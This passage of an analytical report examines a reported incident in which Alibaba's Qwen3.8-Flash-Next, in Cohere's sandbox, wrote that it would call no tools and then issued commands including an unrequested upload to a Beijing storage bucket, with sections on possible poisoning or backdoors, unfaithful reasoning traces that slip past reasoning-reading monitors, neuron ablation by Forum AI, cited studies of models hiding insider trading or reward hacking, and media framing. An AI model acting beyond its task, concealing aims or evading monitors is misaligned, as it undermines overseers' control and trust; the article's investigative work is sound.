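Alibaba could start by searching the training data and the practice runs for the signed-link template and the name "sanmaohe". If the template appeared throughout ordinary web tasks because the software that delivers pages created it, that would be a mundane explanation for the proxy fetches. A small batch of nearly identical conversations, each with an upload unrelated to the task, would look like poisoning, and Alibaba could then check who had added it. In *SilentCall*, about 1,000 such examples often sufficed.

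A search that found no "sanmaohe" would be harder to interpret. It would support what Check Point's replays already suggest, that the model invented the name, but it wouldn't show where the model learned to send test strings. To find that out, Alibaba would have to look for uploads of any short placeholder to any bucket.

Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training. Alibaba could give each copy the same blocked page and see when the proxy fetches begin. If they were already there at the end of pretraining, the training environments would not be the cause. If they became gradually more common during reinforcement learning, Alibaba could compare the scores of attempts that used a storage link with those of attempts that didn't. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to trace its goblins. A sudden jump after one dataset was added would suggest that the dataset was the cause,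 but it wouldn't reveal anyone's motive.

The most convincing check would be to repeat the relevant part of the training without the suspected environment. If the new copy did not invent storage links, Alibaba would have found the cause. Outsiders could not verify this without access to the data, and Alibaba would have an incentive to publish only the results that suited it. Alibaba could solve most of that problem, without publishing the training data, by letting an independent auditor run the search and test the saved copies.

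## Was the model hiding what it was about to do?

Just before Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to Beijing, it wrote in its reasoning trace that it would call no tools. It then issued four commands in the same turn. Cohere described this contradiction in the opening lines of its post, and Reuters reported it in the second sentence of a story with "secretly" in the headline.

If a language model promises not to use any tools and then runs four commands, the promise and the commands may have come from processes that don't check each other, so the contradiction need not be a lie, as it would seem to be in a person. The evidence favours this explanation, but the best of it comes from proxy fetches by a sibling model and so bears only indirectly on the upload attempt.

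### What the model wrote

Reuters reported that the model's reasoning indicated it "would not do such a thing", which sounds as if the model had considered sending data to Beijing and ruled it out. Cohere describes a broader statement, that "zero tools would be triggered", and Constantin and Franzen describe it the same way.

The difference matters because a model must already have a particular upload in mind to deny it, but not to make a general statement about tools. Cohere had asked for a detection rule, which the model could write as plain text, so using no tools was a sensible plan. The sentence would have seemed ordinary if the model had gone on to write the rule.

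Cornelißen, citing The Register, writes that the model also invented an earlier conversation in its trace. This is weak evidence against a hidden plan, because a scheming model needs a fairly accurate idea of its situation, and this one was wrong about what had happened so far.

The invented conversation might also help explain the commands, though this is only a guess. Developers train agents on long working sessions, and a model trained on fragments of them could start writing as if it were in the middle of one. The commands made no sense as a response to Cohere's task, but they might have fitted the invented session.

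One trace can't show that the two faults are connected. If Qwen3.8 models invented an earlier exchange in 1% of first replies, 100,000 first replies would include about 1,000 invented exchanges and, at Cohere's rate, at most one upload attempt. An invented exchange would then be nearly useless as a warning sign.

An unrelated fault that occurs in 1 percent of replies would have only a 1 percent chance of appearing in the one reply with the upload, so the coincidence would still be slightly suspicious. But people searched this trace for oddities after they knew about the upload. If they would have noticed any of twenty kinds of oddity, each occurring independently in 1 percent of replies, about 18 percent of replies would contain at least one.

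### Concealment and mismatch

Concealment would mean that the model represented its aim inside the network and withheld it from the text. The alternative is a mismatch, in which inconsistent processes produced the text and the action and there was no hidden aim.

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play a stock trader who receives an insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. In its private reasoning, it had written that it should not reveal the tip. The researchers could recognise this as concealment because the model's aim appeared in its private reasoning but not in its explanation to the manager.

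In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The explanation didn't match the computation, though there was no reason for the model to hide its arithmetic. It had learned to explain addition from people, who use a different method.

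Cohere's trace lacks the evidence that exposed GPT-4. According to the published accounts, the model wrote nothing about an upload before it wrote the command. The sceptic TechCrunch described, who had read the traces, saw no sign of deliberate hiding. The text alone can't rule out concealment, though, because a model could in principle have an aim without writing it down.

Writing that it would call no tools would have been an inept way to hide the upload, though. The model wrote the upload command in plain text in the same turn, where the software that runs the agent reads every command. The statement only made the commands more conspicuous.

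A better test would be to see whether the model tells the user about the upload afterwards. Cohere's trace ends before the result of the upload, so a tester could add a message about a failed connection and let the model write its final reply. In the *SilentCall* experiments, the same check distinguished a clean model from the backdoored ones. If Flash-Next reported the upload in most of these replies, it would be hard to argue that it was hiding anything. If it consistently left the upload out, that would be much more worrying than the contradiction in the trace.

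*SilentCall* also shows why this question is separate from whether the model had a backdoor. The backdoored models learned to stay silent from their training examples, so the concealment was the work of the people who trained them. A saboteur could train a model the same way, and that model might have no aim of its own to hide. So even strong evidence of a mismatch in Flash-Next would not rule out a backdoor.

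### How a model can contradict itself in one turn

The model writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends it, and then either its answer or a marker that opens a tool call. The sentence about using no tools is part of the text the model continues from, so it should make a tool call less likely. But it can't prevent one, because ordinary agent software doesn't compare the commands with the reasoning.

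Once the model has opened a tool call, it has to put something in it. A detection rule doesn't belong there, so the model writes commands that often occur in texts about curl and intruders. A single unlikely token could therefore have turned a run that was about to end normally into one with four commands and an upload. This would fit the rarity of the behaviour and the clean re-run.

A tester can check this by replaying the recorded reasoning from Cohere's token IDs and computing, in a single calculation, the model's probability of opening a tool call when the reasoning ends.

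If the probability of the tool call was one in several thousand, the contradiction was mostly bad luck. If it was closer to one in two, the model was likely to call a tool even after writing that it wouldn't, and its statements about its next step would be nearly worthless in that situation. A probability that high would not show concealment, but it would give researchers a good reason to look inside the network for what made the tool call so likely.

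### How often traces leave out what matters

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it shows what led the model to its answer or action. They have known for years that many traces aren't faithful.

The best-known measurement is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

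The traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out just to be brief. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in environments with a flaw that let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent.

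Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to Qwen3.8. The experiments also measured omissions, while Flash-Next described its next step incorrectly. Still, if capable models routinely leave out what determined their answer, a trace that doesn't mention the upload is poor evidence that the model was keeping it secret.

Traces are more informative when the task is hard. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued later in 2025 that when a model has to write out the steps to solve a problem, those steps have to appear in the trace. A theft with several stages that depend on each other would probably leave signs there. But the model could write a short curl command with a placeholder in it without working anything out first.

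### What Forum AI found inside a sibling model

The newsletter Forum AI compared the reasoning with the requests in its 512 runs, which produced 74 proxy fetches. It used Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in mid-August, ten days before Flash-Next. The network was blocked, and Forum AI faked the "forbidden" error that triggered the fetches.

The model's reasoning did not mention Alibaba, Aliyun (the Chinese name of Alibaba's cloud business) or the name of the bucket in any of the 74 runs. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that it mentions any of these in fewer than about 4 percent of such runs.

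The model usually wrote that it would try a workaround. In about thirty of the runs it planned to look for a cached copy of the page, in about thirty it planned to try a mirror site, and in ten it mentioned a proxy in general terms. These plans were accurate but left out the Alibaba address, which first appeared in the tool call.

The model probably had enough room to mention where it was going, unless Forum AI turned its reasoning down a long way. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked the model for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and at its default setting it wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning for 3,223 tokens of output.

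Someone who suspects concealment could point to another result from the same runs. The model sent 47 requests to r.jina.ai, an outside company's public page-fetching service, and named the service in its reasoning before 42 of them (89 percent). It never named its own maker's cloud in its reasoning.

This has a simple explanation, though it looks bad at first. People write about r.jina.ai by name, explain what it does and recommend it, so a model can learn to discuss it as an option. The Alibaba address is a long string that follows a template, and the model may never have seen anyone describe it. The model may therefore be able to write the address without being able to discuss it, much as a person can type a password every day but be unable to recite it.

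The model also did not mention its less revealing requests. Only the requests to r.jina.ai disclosed which page it was trying to fetch, so a model trying to hide what it disclosed would have had more reason to leave out those requests than the others.

#### Switching off the neurons

Forum AI then tested when the model selects the address. It identified neurons (small units within the network) responsible for the behaviour and switched them off at different points in a run.

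When Forum AI switched the neurons off during the reasoning, the model made a proxy fetch in 17 of 128 runs, compared with 14 when it left them on. When it switched them off as the model was writing the address, the proxy fetches stopped. If that test also had 128 runs, the probability of seeing none by luck would be less than one in a million.

If the model had chosen the address while reasoning and retained it until the tool call, we would expect switching off these neurons during the reasoning to make some difference. The result suggests that the model decides in general terms to look for a copy of the page, starts a request, and fills in a memorised string when it reaches the address. If so, the model has no plan to contact Alibaba while it is reasoning, and so isn't hiding one.

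With 128 runs in each group, the comparison could have missed a drop of up to about half in the rate of proxy fetches, so the reasoning stage may contribute something. Forum AI also chose neurons that help produce the address, so a plan could be stored in other neurons that it left running. A useful next test would be whether the network's activity at the end of the reasoning predicts which runs will go to Alibaba. If it does, the choice comes earlier than Forum AI's result suggests.

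### How much of this applies to the upload attempt

Forum AI studied a different action in a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, which has far fewer parameters than Flash-Next. The neurons Forum AI found have no exact counterparts in Flash-Next, so researchers would have to search that model for similar ones.

The contradiction in Cohere's trace is also more serious than the omission in Forum AI's runs. Qwen3.8-27B wrote that it would use a workaround and did so, omitting only the destination, whereas Flash-Next called tools after writing that it would call none. A memorised address can explain what Flash-Next wrote once it had begun a command, but not why it began one.

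The destinations in Check Point's replays varied so widely that the model may not even have memorised the upload address. That would still fit the idea that the model came up with the destination as it wrote, and it makes a destination chosen in advance less likely.

Forum AI's study mainly removes a reason for suspicion. It shows that a Qwen3.8 model can repeatedly contact Alibaba's cloud without mentioning it beforehand, apparently because the address only comes up when the model writes it. The absence of Beijing from Flash-Next's reasoning is therefore about what we would expect even if the model had no hidden aim. The study doesn't explain how either model acquired the tendency.

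Researchers could examine the upload attempt more directly by running Cohere's recorded trace through Flash-Next and checking whether the network's activity already pointed to a tool call, or to an upload, while the model was writing that it would call no tools. They would first need to learn what such activity looks like, and could practice on the model's proxy fetches, which are far more common. A clear signal of an upload at that point would be the first real evidence of concealment in this case.

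### Reading the commands instead

Some companies supervise their agents by reading the reasoning, or by having another model read it. Cornelißen therefore considers the contradiction almost more important than the upload, and quotes Cohere's conclusion that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." Both recommend a firmer safeguard, and Cornelißen says companies have to check the actual tool call.

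Forum AI's numbers support this advice. The destination appeared in the reasoning for 42 of the 47 requests to r.jina.ai and none of the 74 proxy fetches, but it appeared in the commands for all 121.

The model's reasoning is still worth keeping. Without it, Forum AI could not have known that the model was looking for a cached copy when it wrote the Alibaba address, and the proxy fetches would have looked much more like an attempt to report back to Alibaba.

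## Did the headlines and Cohere's rivalry with Alibaba distort the story?

Several headlines implied that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had acted on purpose, which Cohere said it could not establish, but the articles themselves were mostly accurate. Cohere's commercial interest shows in its wording and in what it left out, most importantly a comparison with other companies' models. That interest is not a reason to dismiss the upload command, because Cohere published the record of it and other people have independently found related behaviour in Qwen3.8.

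### The headlines and the articles under them

The Reuters headline was "Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test, rival Cohere says". The word "secretly" does not appear in the story, which has two short paragraphs and six bullet points. The full story informed readers well, and Reuters explains in the first bullet that Cohere competes with Qwen. Later bullets cover the failed connection, the rarity of the behaviour and the doubt about its cause, including Cohere's example of an innocent cause, "unscrubbed data" from the places where the model was trained.

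Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) repeated most of that headline, added "in Shock Test" and changed "says" to "Claims". By then Cohere had released its trace and the critics had objected, so IBTimes UK had more reason to be careful than Reuters had on the first afternoon. The result was surprising, but the test itself was a routine exercise from a published benchmark.

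The table shows how five headlines presented the episode and where readers would first find the three facts they most needed.

| Story | Wording about intent | Cohere's role in the headline | Failed connection | Rarity | Doubt about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | "secretly tried" | source and rival | third bullet | fourth bullet | fifth bullet |
| Franzen, VentureBeat | "trying to 'phone home'" | tester | third paragraph | after the first subheading | after the first subheading |
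| Constantin, The Next Web | "tried to send a file" | source | second paragraph | line under the headline | line under the headline |
| IBTimes UK | "Secretly Tried" | source and rival | not in the headline or the line under it | not in the headline or the line under it | not in the headline or the line under it |
| Radar Digital | "tried to send file" | source | line under the headline | line under the headline | line under the headline |

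Radar Digital, a small site for people who run online businesses, fit all three facts into 23 words below its headline, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

All five headlines use some form of "try". The word is fair enough here. Although it usually implies intent, engineers also say that a printer is trying to connect, and nobody takes this as a claim about the printer's motives. "Secretly" and "phone home" imply more than "try" does.

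The word "caught" in VentureBeat's headline is also a problem, because it implies that the model really did what was reported and suggests wrongdoing. The Next Web's "Cohere says" makes clear that the account comes from one company. Franzen's VentureBeat article is much more careful than its headline, and its fourth paragraph reports that developers considered Cohere "clearly conflicted" because it sells competing models.

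TechCrunch reported the sceptical view on the first day. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told The Register that the company had no evidence of a deliberate act and wasn't alleging one, according to Le Recul.

Headlines in other languages varied too. The headline of the Ukrainian article that dated the incident to a Friday said that Alibaba's model tried to send a file to Beijing from Canada. It mentioned neither Cohere nor the test, so a reader could easily have pictured a Canadian company's documents being sent to China. The Taiwanese report that quoted Nick Frosst, another of Cohere's founders, had a Chinese headline saying that Cohere "reveals" the attempt, which treats the company's account as fact. That headline didn't call the attempt secret, but it didn't mention the rivalry either.

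### What people saw without opening the article

When someone shares a link on a social network, the network usually shows a preview with a title, a picture and a short summary. The publisher supplies these, and they can differ from what is on the page.

The Next Web's preview was worse than its article. The headline on the page ended with "in a test", but the preview title dropped those words. The text directly under the page's headline included both the rarity of the result and the doubt about its cause. The preview summary led with Frosst's remark that Qwen models may contact servers in China without prompting. It called this a "rare test result" but left out the doubt about the cause. People who saw only the preview got Cohere's broadest claim, which the upload attempt doesn't support.

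VentureBeat's preview summary, by contrast, said that the behavior occurred less than once per 100,000 calls and that the model produced the requested rule when researchers repeated the prompt. Those details do a good job of balancing the phrase "phone home", at least for people who read the summary under a headline.

Reuters sells its stories to other outlets, so its headline appeared in more places than most. The Peoria, Illinois, music station 93.3 The Drive and the Singapore news site AsiaOne both ran the story with "secretly" in the headline. The preview summaries on both sites stopped before the bullet points, so they included none of the caveats.

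No data got out of the sandbox in Cohere's test, but the pictures also gave the impression that it had. VentureBeat illustrated its story with an AI-generated drawing of a laptop above Canada and a dotted line running from it to China. Radar Digital showed data flowing to servers in China.

Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found in 2014 that a misleading headline can affect what people remember from a factual article, even when they read all of it. One of their test articles reported that burglaries had risen slightly over the past year but fallen a good deal over the decade, and its headline emphasised either the rise or the fall. The Reuters story is similar, since its text is accurate but its headline emphasises something else. Nobody has measured how readers of that story understood it.

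### Did the model act "secretly"?

"Secretly" can mean deliberately hiding an act or only doing it without telling anyone. The record contains no good evidence of an intention to hide the upload. The model wrote the command in plain text, where both the agent software and Cohere's logs could capture it.

The second meaning has some basis. According to Le Recul, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the model's reasoning gave no indication of what it was about to do. A company that supervised its agents only by reading their reasoning would have had no warning. But agents routinely run commands without announcing them first, such as listing the files in a folder, and newspapers would not describe that as acting "secretly".

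Reuters presumably based the word on the contradiction between the model's reasoning and its commands. Le Recul, which read the trace line by line, reports less dramatically than Reuters that the model concluded it should send a short acknowledgement and call no tools.

The headline also ends with "rival Cohere says", which attributes the claim of secrecy to Cohere. Cohere did stress the contradiction, but it also said it couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate. "Unprompted" would have been a better word, because it describes what was strange about the episode, that the task gave no reason for an upload, and doesn't require anyone to know what the model was hiding.

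### Was it "phoning home"?

Software "phones home" when it contacts its maker's servers by itself, usually to send data such as a licence number, a crash report or usage statistics. Much ordinary software does this. It becomes a scandal when the maker hides it or collects more than users agreed to.

The upload attempt matches part of this description, because nobody had asked for the connection and the address belonged to a cloud service run by the model's maker. Someone who glanced at a firewall log would reasonably have called it phoning home.

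To phone home, a program has to send information to someone. Nobody has shown that the bucket belonged to Alibaba, or even that it existed, and the test string contained no information about the user or the machine.

The phrase also suggests a built-in function that runs regularly, but Cohere saw one upload attempt in at least 100,000 calls. The proxy fetches are frequent enough to count as regular. Vals AI found them in its old evaluation records and considered whether they were a case of phoning home. Le Recul reports that Vals AI found no evidence that Qwen models were maliciously contacting China or trying to extract sensitive data.

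VentureBeat's headline put "phone home" in quotation marks, perhaps to signal doubt or to mark the phrase as slang. But because the headline begins with "Cohere's test", some readers will have thought the phrase was a quotation from Cohere. The Next Web handled the idea better by presenting "a deliberate way to call home" as one of two explanations that Cohere could not choose between.

### Files, actions and evaluations

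Some smaller inaccuracies began with Cohere, which wrote in the summary at the top of its post that the model had tried to push "a diagnostic file" to Beijing. "File" is defensible, since the storage service would have saved the string as a small file if the upload had worked, but "diagnostic" is misleading. A diagnostic file normally holds information about the state of a machine, and this one would have held only a placeholder. IBTimes UK changed the phrase to "data" in its headline, which is accurate for any string of characters, but most readers would have thought of their own data.

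Some reporters also changed the unit for Cohere's rate. VentureBeat wrote "evaluation calls" and The Next Web wrote "call", both of which match Cohere's figure. Radar Digital used "evaluations" in the line under its headline and in a subheading, but "calls" in the paragraph below it. Reuters wrote "actions", both for the rate and for Cohere's projection of up to 100 attempts a week.

The choice of unit affects a company's estimate of its own exposure. In Cohere's trace, one turn contained four commands. If a company's agents also issued four commands per turn, and the company counted each command as an "action", 10 million actions in a week would be only 2.5 million turns. At one upload attempt per 100,000 turns, the company should expect up to 25 attempts that week, but Reuters's wording would lead it to expect up to 100.

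The word "evaluations" in Radar Digital's subheading leads to the opposite error, an underestimate. If an evaluation takes 20 calls, a company with 10 million calls a week runs the equivalent of 500,000 evaluations. The subheading would then imply at most five attempts a week, a twentieth of Cohere's estimate.

Reuters also made a minor mistake with dates. It wrote that Chinese models had accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads "over the past year", but the figure comes from a spring report and covers the year before March 2026, so by late October it was more than seven months old.

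### The version that spread furthest from the facts

Le Recul writes that the story spread on social networks as "Qwen leaks your data to China". None of the headlines above went that far. On 31 October, Le Recul published corrections to this version, the first being that the test string contained nobody's data.

Le Recul also corrected critics who thought Cohere's prefilling had produced the upload attempt. The article is useful because it doesn't assume every claim against Alibaba is false just because the most popular one was.

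Even so, Le Recul wrote in its page's browser title that Qwen "a visé Pékin" ("aimed at Beijing") and asked whether local AI is really safe. The article itself says nobody has proved intent. A careful outlet can evidently overstate its findings in a headline without being hostile to Alibaba.

The German trade site KIberblick avoided this. Cornelißen used a headline that translates as "Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: upload attempt to Beijing" and explained in the opening paragraph that the attempt failed and that Cohere couldn't tell why the model had made it.

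### What Cohere stood to gain

Cohere markets itself as a provider of "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a government or company can control without depending on a foreign supplier. It offers to install its models on customers' own machines and lists the public sector among its main markets. A government office that wants a model on its own servers could pay Cohere or download Qwen. Cornelißen points to this conflict of interest, writing that Cohere benefits when public authorities distrust Chinese open-weight models.

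The October finding supported a sales pitch that Cohere had already been making for months. In May 2026 Cohere released its most capable model as open weights and presented it as a secure alternative to Chinese models, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*. Openflows is a weak source because its entry summarizes a story in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit and was drafted with help from an AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

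The opening of Cohere's post reads much like that pitch. It addresses "Security chiefs and policymakers in Ottawa, Washington (DC), London, Berlin, and Tokyo", and says they have been offered two kinds of black box, closed models from the big labs and open-weight models. Cohere competes with the makers of both, so the argument favors Cohere's own models, which the post later promotes as auditable.

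Cohere's summary for search engines is blunter than its post. In it, Cohere invites people to discover how "untrusted open-weight AI models can potentially leak data" and to learn how to protect their enterprise. Companies advertise security services this way, and Cohere was about to sell more of them. It was announcing on its website a plan to acquire AISLE, the security firm behind Cohere Cyber, which had helped run the test. A striking discovery about any model would have been good publicity for the new business.

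Cohere's main technical point weakens its own pitch, because if nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, customers can't find one in Cohere's weights either. To offer something Alibaba doesn't, Cohere would have to let customers or independent auditors examine its training data and practice tasks. Openflows listed as an open question what security assurances Cohere provided with its May release to justify calling it a secure alternative.

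A customer may still have good reasons to trust a Canadian company more than a Chinese one. For example, a Canadian buyer can sue Cohere in a Canadian court, and Chinese law can require companies to help the state's intelligence services. These reasons don't depend on the upload attempt.

### What a commercial motive can change

Cohere's interest could easily have affected which model it reported on. Strange outputs are common enough that a lab testing many models will almost always have some to choose from. If a lab runs ten models for 100,000 calls each, and each model produces something alarming once in 100,000 calls on average, the lab should expect about ten alarming records. The chance of getting none is roughly one in 22,000. The lab could then publish a record from a competitor's model and leave out the others without writing anything false.

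There is no evidence that Cohere did this, but readers can't rule it out, because Cohere hasn't published the results of the same tests on other models. The most telling omission is the results for Cohere's own models. The company has the sandbox and the benchmark, so it could run the comparison and publish it without anyone's permission. If its models never wrote an unrequested upload in several hundred thousand calls, publishing that result would be excellent advertising.

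A motive can also affect how a company describes a result. Cohere interpreted the metadata address as an attempt to steal credentials, although the address has innocent explanations. It also chose which hosts to put on its watchlist, and so which addresses counted as suspicious. A researcher with nothing to sell might have made the same decisions, but Cohere's interpretations deserve less weight than its raw data.

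The raw data are harder to distort because the model is public, so anyone can feed the released token IDs back into it and compute how likely it was to produce each one. An invented transcript would probably contain many tokens that the model almost never writes in that position. A genuine but rare run should contain mostly likely tokens, with perhaps one or two unlikely ones where the model began to behave unusually.

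This check cannot detect whether someone at Cohere inserted a single token to push the model into a tool call, because the record would look the same if the model had picked that token by chance. Nothing suggests that anyone inserted one, and Cohere says the run was unaided, but readers have only Cohere's word for that and for the number of calls it made.

Other people have found related behaviour, which is the best protection against Cohere's bias. Users complained about proxy fetches weeks before Cohere's post, when they had no reason to help its sales. Zenity and Check Point sell security products, so they benefit when companies worry about AI agents. But neither was promoting a rival to Qwen, and Check Point published results that weakened the case for a backdoor. These findings don't reproduce the upload attempt, but they make it much harder to believe that Cohere invented the problem.

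Cohere's critics weren't all neutral either. Clément Delangue, who asked the company for more evidence, runs Hugging Face, which depends on people being willing to download models. His request was reasonable whatever his motives, and Cohere's data should also be judged on their merits.

### Cohere's defence

Cohere can point out that it published facts that weakened its own story. It reported that the behaviour was very rare and that a second run with the same prompt had produced a correct rule. Outsiders would not have known about the second run otherwise, and the story would have been more frightening without it. A company that only wanted to damage Alibaba would probably have left it out.

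Cohere also released the trace, the token IDs and a script on the day of the announcement, but only after developers asked. This counts slightly against Cohere, since a company that expects scrutiny should publish its evidence with its claims. Still, the delay was only hours, and the files helped critics make much better objections. Without the script, they could not have shown that it begins just before the web address.

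Cohere did not accuse Alibaba of planting anything. The title of its post doesn't mention Alibaba or China, and Zhang's statement to The Register is hard to misunderstand. Cohere also didn't write the headlines that used the word "secretly".

This last defence is weaker than the other two. The post gave two possible explanations, a training artifact and a deliberate mechanism, and Cohere said it couldn't tell which was right. That is true, but Cohere could have said an accident was more likely without claiming to be certain. Zhang said that Cohere's own models had developed odd behaviours in training, so the company had first-hand experience of innocent causes. Leaving the question open was accurate, but it also left room for the more alarming headlines.

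### What Cohere asked governments to do

Cornelißen reports that Cohere also used the post to ask governments to set requirements for the origin of AI models. It also asked them to say whether their limits on Chinese AI cover models that people run on their own computers.

The second request was timely because, about a week before the post, the US government had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer. An agency under such an order needs to know whether "products" means only the company's app and online service or also includes a model that the agency has downloaded and runs itself. The risks differ because only the online service automatically receives whatever users type. Agencies need this clarified even though Cohere would profit from a broad definition.

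Cohere probably didn't hold the finding back to coincide with the order, although the timing looks convenient. If the Ukrainian report is right that the incident happened on a Friday, presumably 23 October, the model wrote its upload command after the order, and Cohere published three days later. The order may have encouraged Cohere to publish quickly, since officials and reporters were already thinking about Chinese AI.

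The request for rules on origin is harder to justify with this evidence. Such rules would exclude some of Cohere's cheapest competitors from government contracts. To show that they would also make governments safer, Cohere would need evidence that models from certain countries attempt unrequested uploads more often than models from elsewhere, and it hasn't published that comparison.

Rules on origin would also be hard to apply. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and people outside China have presumably modified many of them and republished them under their own names. A government would have to decide whether a Canadian company's modified version of Qwen is Chinese, and how much retraining would change the answer. Requiring agencies to block unapproved addresses would be a simpler way to stop an agent from sending files to them, and it would cover Cohere's models too.
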